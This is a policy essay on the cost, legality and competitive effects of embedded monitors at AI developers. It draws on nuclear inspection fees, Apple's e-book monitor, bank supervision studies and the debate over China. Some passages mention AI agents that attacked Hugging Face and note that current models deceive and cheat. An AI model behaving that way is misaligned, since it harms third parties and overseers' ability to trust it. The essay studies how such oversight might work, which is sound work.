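The EU's AI Act avoids much of this difficulty by relying on requests. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information doesn't settle whether the developer is complying or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The evaluators can ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. A developer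 that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't provide for resident monitors or standing access to staff messages, so it demands less than Amodei does there. But it goes further than the FRONTIER Act's reporting system, because the Commission can obtain access for its own experts without relying on an evaluator the developer has hired. American developers that offer their models in Europe have to comply and can challenge the Commission's decisions only in the EU's courts.

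## What would monitoring cost, and would it shield the largest companies?

Even if a monitoring law survived in court, business critics say, monitors would cost too much for what they find, and an expense the largest companies can easily absorb could cripple a smaller rival. The second objection is more serious, because a law that kept challengers out would strengthen the few companies it was meant to restrain.

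### What the money would buy

Monitors' pay is the easiest cost to estimate. The company also pays for the time employees spend answering monitors' questions, engineers spend setting up accounts that show monitors only some systems, and lawyers spend arguing over which systems those should be. These costs don't appear on a monitor's invoice, and no AI company has published figures for them.

Nuclear power has the best public figures on the cost of stationing people on site. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 170.12 Payment of fees*, a plant pays for all of its resident inspectors' time except leave and hours spent helping at another site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the current rate at $337 an hour, so an inspector who works about 1,800 hours a year costs the plant roughly $600,000. The inspector earns far less, because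 pay and benefits for the staff who do the billable work make up only 46% of the costs behind the rate. The rest is support staff and administration. The rate rose from $318 a year earlier, mainly because the agency lost staff and had fewer hours over which to spread the overheads.

Resident inspectors account for a small part of what a nuclear plant pays in regulatory fees. Each of the country's 95 reactors owes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a flat annual fee of $5.55 million, which covers work the commission can't bill to a particular plant, and $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors. The commission also expects to collect $158.6 million for inspections and licence reviews, or about $1.7 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $7.5 million per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran 90% of the time and sold its power at $50 a megawatt-hour would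 earn about $394 million a year, so the fees would take around 2% of its revenue.

The largest sum promised toward monitoring AI developers is in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. At $600,000 per person per year, that would pay for more than 650 people. But the money is for building capacity, which includes testing models and their safeguards, and The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Accenture may also work for other developers. The figure is therefore a forecast of what a new line of business might need, and is of little use for estimating the cost of monitoring one company.

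METR's work at Anthropic is on a much smaller scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In September, Anthropic was discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. METR now has six people at Anthropic, who would cost about $3.6 million a year at the nuclear rate. Covering six developers the same way would cost more than $20 million a year, which is a lot to ask a nonprofit's donors to give indefinitely.

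### Apple's antitrust monitor

Apple's experience shows that a monitor can cause bitter conflict without costing much. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had organised a conspiracy with five publishers to raise the price of e-books when it launched the iPad in 2010. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to assess them. The department and the states that had sued Apple nominated him and approved the terms on which Apple had to pay him.

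Bromwich, Apple's ebooks antitrust monitor, proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% "administrative fee". He also wanted $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer because he lacked that expertise. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), he billed $138,432 within two weeks of his appointment. Parloff (2015), in *Rocky term of Apple's ebooks antitrust monitor will expire Friday*, put the total for the first six months at more than $869,000 and noted that no later invoices were public. iMore's *iBooks anti-trust monitor once again under fire for antics, billings* gives a higher figure of $2.65 million, but takes it from a newspaper opinion piece.

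Apple objected at least as much to the scope and timing of Bromwich's inquiries. The court had told him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple assumed he would wait until then, but he asked to interview directors within six days. When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and then to the whole board, urging them to deal with him directly. He told one director that his job required him to "crawl into a company". He wanted to interview every senior executive and board member, including the designer Jony Ive and former vice president Al Gore. Apple complained in court of a "broad and amorphous inquisition", according to KSL. It asked Cote to suspend the monitoring and then to remove Bromwich. She refused both requests in January 2014.

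Apple won a partial victory on appeal. In February 2014 the appeals court declined to suspend the monitoring, but only after the government's lawyers had accepted a narrow reading of Bromwich's job. He could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was suitable and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to the programme.

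In May 2015 the Second Circuit let Bromwich stay on as Apple's monitor. The judges held that the size of his fee was no reason to remove him, because Apple would have to pay any replacement too. They were much more critical of the pay arrangement. Bromwich had negotiated his pay with Apple's adversaries, and billing by the hour gave Apple grounds to suspect him of widening and prolonging the work. The judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They also criticised him for letting the government file his statement as part of its case against Apple.

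One of the three judges, Jesse Furman, agreed with the ruling but added that Apple was partly to blame. Cote had set up a quick procedure for disputes, and Apple had mostly ignored it while its grievances piled up. Apple waited nearly two months to complain to her about the hourly rate. Once it did, she sent the parties to a mediator, and the rate fell to $1,000.

Neither side asked to extend Bromwich's appointment as Apple's monitor when it ran out in October 2015. Cote (2015), in *United States v. Apple Inc*, wrote that Apple had adopted the vast majority of his recommendations and had entirely revamped its compliance programme. Apple's lawyers also called the programme a success, but they had a reason to because they wanted the monitor gone, and there is no way to know whether he prevented another violation.

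Apple could afford Bromwich's fees, and the appeals judges didn't think it was pleading hardship. The larger burdens were the demands on executives' time and two years of litigation, and Apple's own legal bills may well have exceeded those fees. Bromwich's earlier clients had accepted monitors in settlements and cooperated with him. A developer that admits a monitor only because a law requires it is more likely to behave like Apple than like Anthropic, so compulsory monitoring may be more burdensome than METR's smooth start suggests.

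The court calmed the dispute by limiting Bromwich to policies and training. An embedded monitor at an AI company couldn't work within that limit, because the monitor's main purpose is to learn whether people follow the safety plan. A monitoring law would need to state this wider remit from the start, provide a quick way to settle disputes, and give the company a reason to use it.

### Controlling what monitors charge

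The Justice Department has since tried to limit the cost of the monitors it imposes on companies in criminal cases. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025) told Criminal Division prosecutors to cap monitors' hourly rates. A monitor must submit a budget for the whole job and an updated estimate before each phase, and can't charge more than the approved amount without written permission. The cost must be proportionate to the crime, the profits of the business involved, and the company's size and risk. The monitor, the company and the prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year.

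Before the new rules, hardly anyone restrained monitors' spending, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). Companies were wary of complaining about someone who would report on them, and the government was reluctant to interfere, so some people called the arrangement a "blank check". Morgan Lewis is a law firm that advises companies, but one of the lawyers who wrote the analysis had served on the committee that selects monitors. The new rules would not have helped Apple, because the case it lost was civil.

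Rate caps and approved budgets would suit AI monitors well. An agency should approve the budget, because a company with that power could leave the monitor understaffed. The test of proportion would need rewriting for developers that have committed no crime, since there would be no offense whose severity could be measured. The budget would also have to be set annually, because the work has no end date.

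Galeotti also told prosecutors that a company doesn't need a monitor if its main regulator can oversee it well enough. This sensibly avoids paying for oversight twice, but it would spare few AI developers a monitor at present, because no American regulator supervises how they train their models.

### An illustrative budget

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer has 20 monitors, each costing $600,000 a year including overheads, for a total of $12 million a year. The table compares that with the cost of two monitors for companies of different sizes.

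| Developer's annual revenue | 20 monitors ($12 million) | 2 monitors ($1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12% | 1.2% |
| $500 million | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| $5 billion | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| $50 billion | 0.024% | 0.0024% |

The hidden costs could double these figures. If every monitor took up half the time of an employee who cost the company $1 million a year, 20 monitors would use up another $10 million. With $3 million for secure systems and lawyers, the total would be $25 million. That is still only 0.05% of $50 billion, so cost alone is a poor argument against monitors at the largest developers. (The cost of any delay they caused is a separate matter and could be far larger.)

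A company with $100 million in revenue would pay 12% of it for the same team, before any hidden costs. Supporters can fairly reply that such a company wouldn't need 20 monitors, but even with two, it would pay 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company pays for 20. Some burdens also shrink very little with company size. A small developer still has to separate its safety records from its legal advice and personnel files, and its few senior researchers are the people the monitors will most want to question.

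Comparing the cost with revenue overstates the burden on some young companies, which are funded by investors and spend far more than they earn. If the company with $100 million in revenue spent $1 billion a year on research, 20 monitors would take 1.2% of its research budget. Its investors would notice that, but probably wouldn't abandon the company over it. Monitoring would do the most harm to developers with both low revenue and little capital, so a law has to exempt them or pay for their monitors.

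### Stigler's theory and Sacks's charge

Established companies can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals more. The economist George Stigler's classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. A few companies that each stand to gain a great deal will organise to get these favours, and they will face no organised opposition from their millions of customers because each customer loses only a little.

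Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways.

Sacks believes that Anthropic is following this pattern. In March, in remarks quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America, he said the company wanted a "permissioning regime" for models and chips that would keep new entrants out. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but thought the effect would be the same. In his September post, which Townhall reprinted, he wrote that the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI wanted evaluators to police weren't at the frontier, and that the two companies also wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel.

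He is right that if a developer needed approval to train or release a model, whoever influenced the approvals could keep competitors out, as the airlines did. A monitor who only observes and reports cannot refuse anyone entry. The monitor's cost could still deter a small company, but would hardly matter to a rival that spends billions of dollars on chips. So the charge is strong against licensing and pre-release approval, but fairly weak against monitors at large companies who have no power over releases.

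A competitor's lag also matters little for safety. A developer that trails the leaders by nine months will soon have a model about as capable as their current one, and if theirs needs monitoring, so will the follower's. Sacks would have a better case if the leaders' monitors were to look only for dangers that appeared at the very frontier, but the Hugging Face attack came from agents whose abilities other developers are likely to reproduce.

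Capture is more plausible in the parts of Amodei's plan that go beyond monitoring. Stigler would expect the leading companies to lobby for a limit on how fast every developer could improve, which would preserve their advantage, rather than a limit on how capable any model could be, which would let the others catch up. The leaders might also influence the standards that monitors apply, for example by getting their own testing methods adopted. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

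### Which developers should the law cover?

Supporters of monitoring usually answer the worry about small companies by saying that the law would cover only the largest. Bank supervision works this way to some extent, since the Federal Reserve assigned dedicated teams to the eight largest banks. An exemption can even have the opposite effect to the one Stigler predicted, because small companies avoid a cost that their largest competitors have to pay. Whether an exemption would work for AI depends on how the law measures size.

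Legislators first used computing power to determine which developers to regulate. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, together with its affiliates. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish certain facts about new frontier models, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 doesn't require monitors or outside audits, so its thresholds determine who has to write documents, which costs much less than hosting a team of monitors.

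The 10^26 threshold was always a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research suggesting that models above it were especially likely to be catastrophic. They say the proxy began to fail in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that used the same threshold. That month, OpenAI also released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The smaller model would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

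The problem was much worse by the end of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 would still count Anthropic as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but the duties attached to each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it. Even a very rich developer would escape the law if it reached the same abilities entirely below the threshold.

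Lowering the threshold would catch those models, along with a growing number of harmless ones as computing power gets cheaper. It would also cover the smaller companies that supporters promise to exempt. Someone also has to count the operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the work one model does to produce training data for another. A company near the threshold could arrange its training to stay below it, and officials would then need to audit its methods just to find out whether the law applied.

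Revenue is easier to check, because companies already have to account for it. But a developer that keeps its best model for its own research may have little revenue. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $30 billion over three years but had revenue of $4 billion a year would not have to hire an IVO. Congress could close this gap by changing "and" to "or", though the duties would then also apply to some companies that have high revenue but do only moderately ambitious AI research.

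Research spending corresponds more closely to what monitors need to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording, with an illustrative threshold, that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending is a good idea because it would bring a new company under the law before it trained its first large model, while a three-year total might not do so until afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a spending trigger would need updating less often than one based on models, and that legislators without technical training could follow the changes.

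Spending is a flawed measure. A company could label some of its research as product development or move it to a subsidiary. An efficient developer with dangerous models might spend too little to be covered, even if a wasteful one with mediocre models had to admit monitors. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model that cost $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years. The best rule would probably set a spending threshold but also let officials add a smaller developer whose models had shown dangerous abilities on a published test. Officials could abuse that power to harass a company they disliked, so its use should depend on the test result, and the company should have a right to appeal.

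A high threshold mostly answers the objection about startups. A company that has just crossed it would still pay a larger share of its revenue than the largest companies do. But at $5 billion in revenue, 20 monitors would cost 0.24% of revenue, which seems unlikely to decide whether a challenger succeeds. A sharp cut-off may do more harm than the cost, since it gives a company just below it a reason to delay an investment or spin off a division. Adding monitors gradually as a developer grew would weaken that incentive.

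Exempt companies might also come under pressure from their customers. If banks or hospitals came to treat a monitor's report as proof of safety, a startup without a report would lose contracts or have to buy one. Supporters could lessen this problem by offering small developers a cheaper, optional review. But if the largest companies gain an advantage because customers care about safety, that is not regulatory capture in the usual sense.

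### Developers that publish their models

Some developers release the weights of their models, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter them. These open-weight models can substitute for the leading companies' paid services. According to Stigler's theory, those companies would want rules that hold back such substitutes, so a monitoring law has to be written so that it doesn't do this by accident.

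A revenue threshold may miss an open-weight developer that gives its models away, while a spending threshold would treat it like any other company that spends as much. Monitors could watch it train a model as they would at a closed developer. But an order to halt after release would accomplish little, because copies would be on thousands of computers the company doesn't control. This strengthens the case for monitoring open-weight developers before release, but it also increases the temptation to require approval for release. Such a requirement would burden open-weight developers most, since they can't promise to fix or withdraw a model later.

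The law also has to define who counts as the developer after someone else alters a model. A university group that adapts a published model for chemistry cannot host monitors and does not know how the original company trained it. The final version of SB 1047 would have treated someone who adapted a covered model as a developer only if they used a large amount of computing power that cost more than $10 million. A similar threshold in a monitoring law would protect nearly all academics and hobbyists. It would leave a gap if cheap changes could make a safe model dangerous, but stationing monitors with thousands of small users would be an impractical way to close it.

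Congress can't station monitors at some open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, which is Chinese. An American open-weight company could then complain that it had to pay for monitoring while its closest foreign competitor didn't. At $12 million a year, that complaint would be minor for a company the size of Meta but fair for an American startup, which is another reason to set the spending threshold high.

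### Who should pay?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their IVOs. Having the monitored company pay is simple and puts the cost on the business that creates the risk, but it gives the monitor a reason to keep the client happy.

In nuclear regulation, the government collects the money through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. Inspectors' pay therefore doesn't depend on the plant's goodwill. But the annual charge is hard on small operators because the commission splits it equally among operating reactors, so the charge for a small conventional reactor is the same as for one twice its size. The commission has a variable fee for new small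 modular reactors, though none is operating in the United States yet. Companies that apply to build advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for certain services instead of $337, because Congress excluded most overheads from their rate.

An AI scheme could avoid the problem from the start by charging in proportion to revenue or research spending. Suppose two developers with revenues of $50 billion and $5 billion each need $12 million of monitoring. If each paid for its own monitors, the smaller would pay ten times as large a share of its revenue. With a common levy of about 0.044% of revenue, the larger would pay $21.8 million and the smaller $2.2 million. The larger company could rightly complain that it was subsidising a competitor. But if a leading developer argued for compulsory monitors and then refused such a levy, Sacks's suspicions would be much easier to believe.

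Taxpayers could pay instead, as they do for most police work. Large developers would then have no cost advantage except in staff time, but people who got no benefit from the companies would be paying to check them. Congress could also weaken the monitors by cutting their budget. A levy set in law would be steadier, though somebody would have to control the monitoring body's spending. Congress capped the annual fee for a reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now setting fixed caps on the fees for many of its reviews. An AI levy would need a similar ceiling, and budgets that the developers could see and challenge. Without a ceiling, developers would be giving the monitoring body the kind of "blank check" that the Justice Department stopped giving its own monitors.

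## Would monitoring slow AI development or help China catch up?

Delay could cost a developer far more than monitors' pay. The obvious cause of delay is waiting for officials to allow the release of a finished model, which earns nothing in the meantime. That can only happen if someone has the power to approve or halt. Monitors who only observe and report don't make anyone wait, but staff who know they are being watched may work more cautiously and get less done. Much of the evidence that critics use against monitoring actually concerns permission requirements.

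### Waiting for permission

In August Sacks argued that an AI regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for tests and approval. Sacks also thought the agency would handicap the United States against China, because China would not adopt the same constraints.

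A queue would be expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months. Ball explains in Hyperdimensional that competitors then release models that are as good, and profit margins shrink.

Suppose a new model brings in $100 million a week more than the one it replaces, for the 12 weeks until rivals match it. That would be about 8% of Anthropic's weekly revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August. A three-week wait would cost the developer $300 million, or 12 times the $25 million a year that 20 monitors might cost. If every American developer had to wait three weeks, each would lose less because its American rivals would be late too, but a Chinese rival would not have to wait.

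Ball also worries about the data centres now under construction, which make sense only if developers can sell to the whole world. If officials let only about a hundred companies use the best models, investors might panic. He thinks the damage could spread to energy and battery companies that are expanding to meet demand from AI.

Kahn replies that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people approve of licensing drivers. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it doesn't address speed, because a three-week delay could hurt an AI developer much more than it would hurt a restaurant.

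Neither METR's arrangement with Anthropic nor the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but some developers might still delay releases. An executive who expected a critical report from an IVO next month might hold back a release until she had read it, and her largest customers might insist that she wait. Under Wills's proposed scheme, some delays would be deliberate, because supervisors could time releases to give institutions responsible for public safety a chance to adapt first.

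### Being watched while working

Monitors who can't stop anything will still take up employees' time. If 20 monitors each occupied half of one employee's week, the company would lose the work of ten people, or 0.5% of a research staff of 2,000. The slowdown could be larger than 0.5%, because the monitors will mostly want to question senior people whose decisions everyone else is waiting for. Delays also hold up more work than they used to, because AI agents can run experiments all night and then sit idle until somebody tells them what to try next.

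Monitoring could slow development more by making staff cautious than by taking up their time in meetings. A researcher with an odd idea for a training method might feel she has to write a justification in case the monitor asks about it, and she may drop the idea if it probably won't work anyway. A manager might order another safety test mainly to avoid being reported for skipping it. Staff who fear being quoted in a public report may put less in writing, leaving colleagues with fewer messages to learn from.

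Supporters of monitoring want some of this caution, since an extra test that finds a fault is worth a week's delay. But an outsider can't easily tell such a test from a wasteful one that only protects a manager's reputation. The effect probably also depends on what the monitor can do. Employees have more reason to be guarded with an official whose report could lead to a halt than with METR's team, which Anthropic invited in and encourages staff to talk to.

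Accidents cause delays too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks. In mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added controls, partly because of the attack and partly because it had judged that another model, Astra, posed a critical hacking risk. A monitor who noticed the agents' behaviour early might have saved OpenAI more time than the company would have spent answering questions for a year, though nobody knows whether a monitor would have noticed it.

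### Studies of regulation and innovation

Critics have good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation even when nobody has to wait for approval. When French companies reach 50 employees, they must fund a works council with at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm with 48 employees therefore has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow.

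Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The impact of regulation on innovation* that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. That alone doesn't prove much, since firms of different sizes differ in other ways, so they also studied how firms responded when demand grew in foreign markets they already supplied. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

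Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the national effect. The duties acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms innovating less, since the duties reduced what they gained from growing. The harm was confined to patents for small improvements, apparently because firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway preferred to try for a major innovation.

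The French study supports the idea that permanent duties can discourage innovation even when no official refuses permission. But its 5.7% figure would be a poor forecast for AI. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue made a 10% profit, a $25 million monitoring bill would equal 0.5% of that profit, about a fifth of the French burden. Labour rules also become more expensive as a firm hires people, while a monitoring team need not grow at the same rate. Results elsewhere vary too, and some earlier studies that Aghion and colleagues cite found that employment protection increased innovation, perhaps because workers who can't easily lose their jobs are more willing to put effort into new ideas.

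Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect on phone apps. Their study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the law didn't just remove apps that nobody wanted.

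However, Google was cleaning up its store at the same time. In a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers pointed out that the number of apps began to drop in late March, almost two months before the law took effect, when 116,654 disappeared in one day. Google had announced that it would remove outdated apps and was getting better at catching clones. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only a few per cent of its total between the second and third quarters of 2018. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% over the year.

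These are strong objections to blaming the law for the loss of a third of all apps, but they matter less for Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether. The Oxford researchers themselves accept that the law may have made some apps unviable.

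Janßen and colleagues explain that losing many small projects can matter because developers can't predict which app will succeed. A rule that discourages a thousand unpromising apps will also discourage a few that people would have loved. A law that covers only the largest AI developers won't have this effect on startups, but it could discourage small experiments inside a large developer if each one needed a log entry or an explanation for a monitor. Monitors could avoid most of the harm by reading records that researchers already keep and asking for new paperwork only when an experiment is dangerous.

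### Did inspectors make nuclear power expensive?

Opponents of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators ruined. American plants did become far more expensive. Van Doren, in *Nuclear Power*, reports that the United States built 107 plants from 1967 to 1978, and that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Most industries get cheaper with practice, but Eash-Gates et al. (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that later plants cost more than the first of their kind.

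Analysts still disagree about how much of the rise in nuclear plant costs was due to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says most observers blame growing regulation for making plants burdensome to build. It notes that indirect costs, such as engineers and managers, made up 72% of the cost increase among plants built between 1976 and 1988. But MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* says changes in safety rules could account for only some of the excess cost, and Van Doren blames falling productivity in construction. These explanations overlap, because crews get less done when they have to wait for designs to be revised to meet new rules.

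In its review of 1973, the government's own Atomic Energy Commission listed changes in regulatory procedure and licensing delays as causes, but also late equipment, inflation and a shortage of skilled workers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*.

Resident inspectors can't have caused the early cost increases, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only began stationing them at plants in the late 1970s. They may have added to later increases by finding faults that builders had to correct. But the large regulatory costs come from licensing and from rules that change partway through construction. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, says that an application for a new reactor costs $50–100 million in fees before building starts, and that the review takes six years on average. A resident inspector costs about $600,000 a year,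 while a year's delay to a half-built plant costs $350 million in interest if the owner has already spent $5 billion and the rate is 7%.

Pielke also notes that some countries avoided the American rise in costs. Those countries inspect their reactors too, so inspection alone is a poor explanation for the rise. The nuclear record is a serious warning against pre-release approval for AI and requirements that change during training, but it gives little reason to oppose on-site monitors who only observe and report.

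### Evidence from bank supervision

The closest evidence on the effect of monitors comes from banks. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's staff pay most attention to its largest banks, but the districts' largest banks differ greatly in size. In 2014 the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A bank of a given size can therefore get much more attention in one district than it would in another.

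Records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this, showing that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on the largest banks in a district, roughly the top five, as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these banks with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

The closely supervised banks were safer. Their share of bad loans was about a quarter lower, though this difference only just met a loose standard of statistical significance. Their earnings varied much less from year to year, especially in downturns. Yet they were about as profitable as the other banks and grew slightly faster, though the difference in growth could easily be due to chance. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors give a bank's own risk managers more influence, push it to buy better data systems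 and pass on good practice from other banks. They could not test which of these mattered.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied the effects of a sudden loss of supervisors. In September 1983, the office overseeing savings and loan associations, a type of savings bank, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 institutions, and normal scrutiny didn't return for about two years.

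The savings banks responded by taking more risks. They grew 15–21% more than similar institutions elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 risky property investments made up about seven percentage points more of their assets. They also used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger than it was. Commercial banks in the same area, which had different supervisors, did not show the same changes, so a local property boom is an unlikely explanation. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts lent about 250 staff for an intensive round of inspections. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 extra failures, costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, to the lapse. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), also concludes that weaker oversight led to riskier lending, faster growth and costlier failures.

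The two studies' findings on growth seem to conflict. Extra supervision didn't slow the banks' growth in the first study, but the savings banks in the second grew much faster once supervisors had gone. Going from little supervision to a normal amount may restrain a firm more than going from a normal amount to twice as much. Much of the extra growth in Texas and its neighbours also wasn't worth having, since taxpayers ended up paying for it.

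Other research gives critics a bit more support. In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found that banks lent more after their local supervisory office closed, and then failed more often in the crisis of 2008–09. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (2022), Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz found that large banks had higher profits and lower compliance costs after a 2018 law freed them from some rules, but also took more risk. Hirtle and Kovner surveyed the research and found less agreement on whether supervision reduces lending than on whether it reduces risk. They warned on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, that the apparent "free lunch" might not last if supervision increased dramatically. Several of these researchers work for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, so it matters that they published results showing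 some drawbacks of supervision.

For AI, the bank studies are good evidence that close attention from outsiders doesn't have to slow a company's growth. They show less about invention, because none measured how many new products banks developed. Hirtle and colleagues also had to leave out the very largest banks, which have the biggest resident teams, because there were no comparable banks to match them with.

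A bank that makes fewer bad loans keeps the money it would have lost, which helps explain how supervision could reduce risk without reducing profit. An AI developer may not get the same reward. If monitors prevent an attack that would have mainly harmed other companies, the developer bears the cost of the precautions and others get most of the benefit. Monitoring could therefore be worthwhile for the public and still slow the company down.

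The supervisors who left Little Rock also had more power than observers. They could press a board of directors to correct a problem, while separate examiners, who checked the accounts, could not ask for corrections. The supervisors' departure is therefore better evidence for monitors with some influence than for monitors who only watch. If AI monitors need that influence to reduce risk, they will probably also slow some work.

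### Slowing down on purpose

Supporters of monitoring can't simply promise that it won't slow AI, because its best-known advocate, Amodei, wants AI to slow down and wants evaluators partly to verify that it does. He expects progress to seem fast even so, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment.

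He didn't always think this. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the faults that worried them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those faults.

Monitors would make a slowdown possible by helping developers trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose two developers each agree to use no more than a fifth of their computing power to have AI improve AI. Each would suspect the other of cheating, and each would lose a great deal if it were the only one to comply. A monitor at each company could confirm that both were complying. The slowdown would come from the agreement, since monitors alone would slow development very little.

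This distinction won't reassure someone who opposes any limit. A limit that nobody can check is unlikely to last, so Sacks could reasonably oppose even harmless monitors because they would make a limit practical. Supporters would be more candid if they defended monitoring both because it could help find dangers with little delay and because it would give governments or companies a way to slow development if they decided to. A law could keep these two uses separate by giving monitors no role in any limit on pace unless Congress separately voted for such a limit.

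### China

Sacks made his main argument about China in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of coding website interfaces, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and said the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

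No American developer had resident evaluators in July, so Kimi K3 isn't evidence against monitors. The June restrictions kept Fable off the market for 18 days, but Moonshot must have started work on Kimi K3 well before then. Front-end coding is also a narrow test. In December the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest American ones, and American developers had better models they hadn't released.

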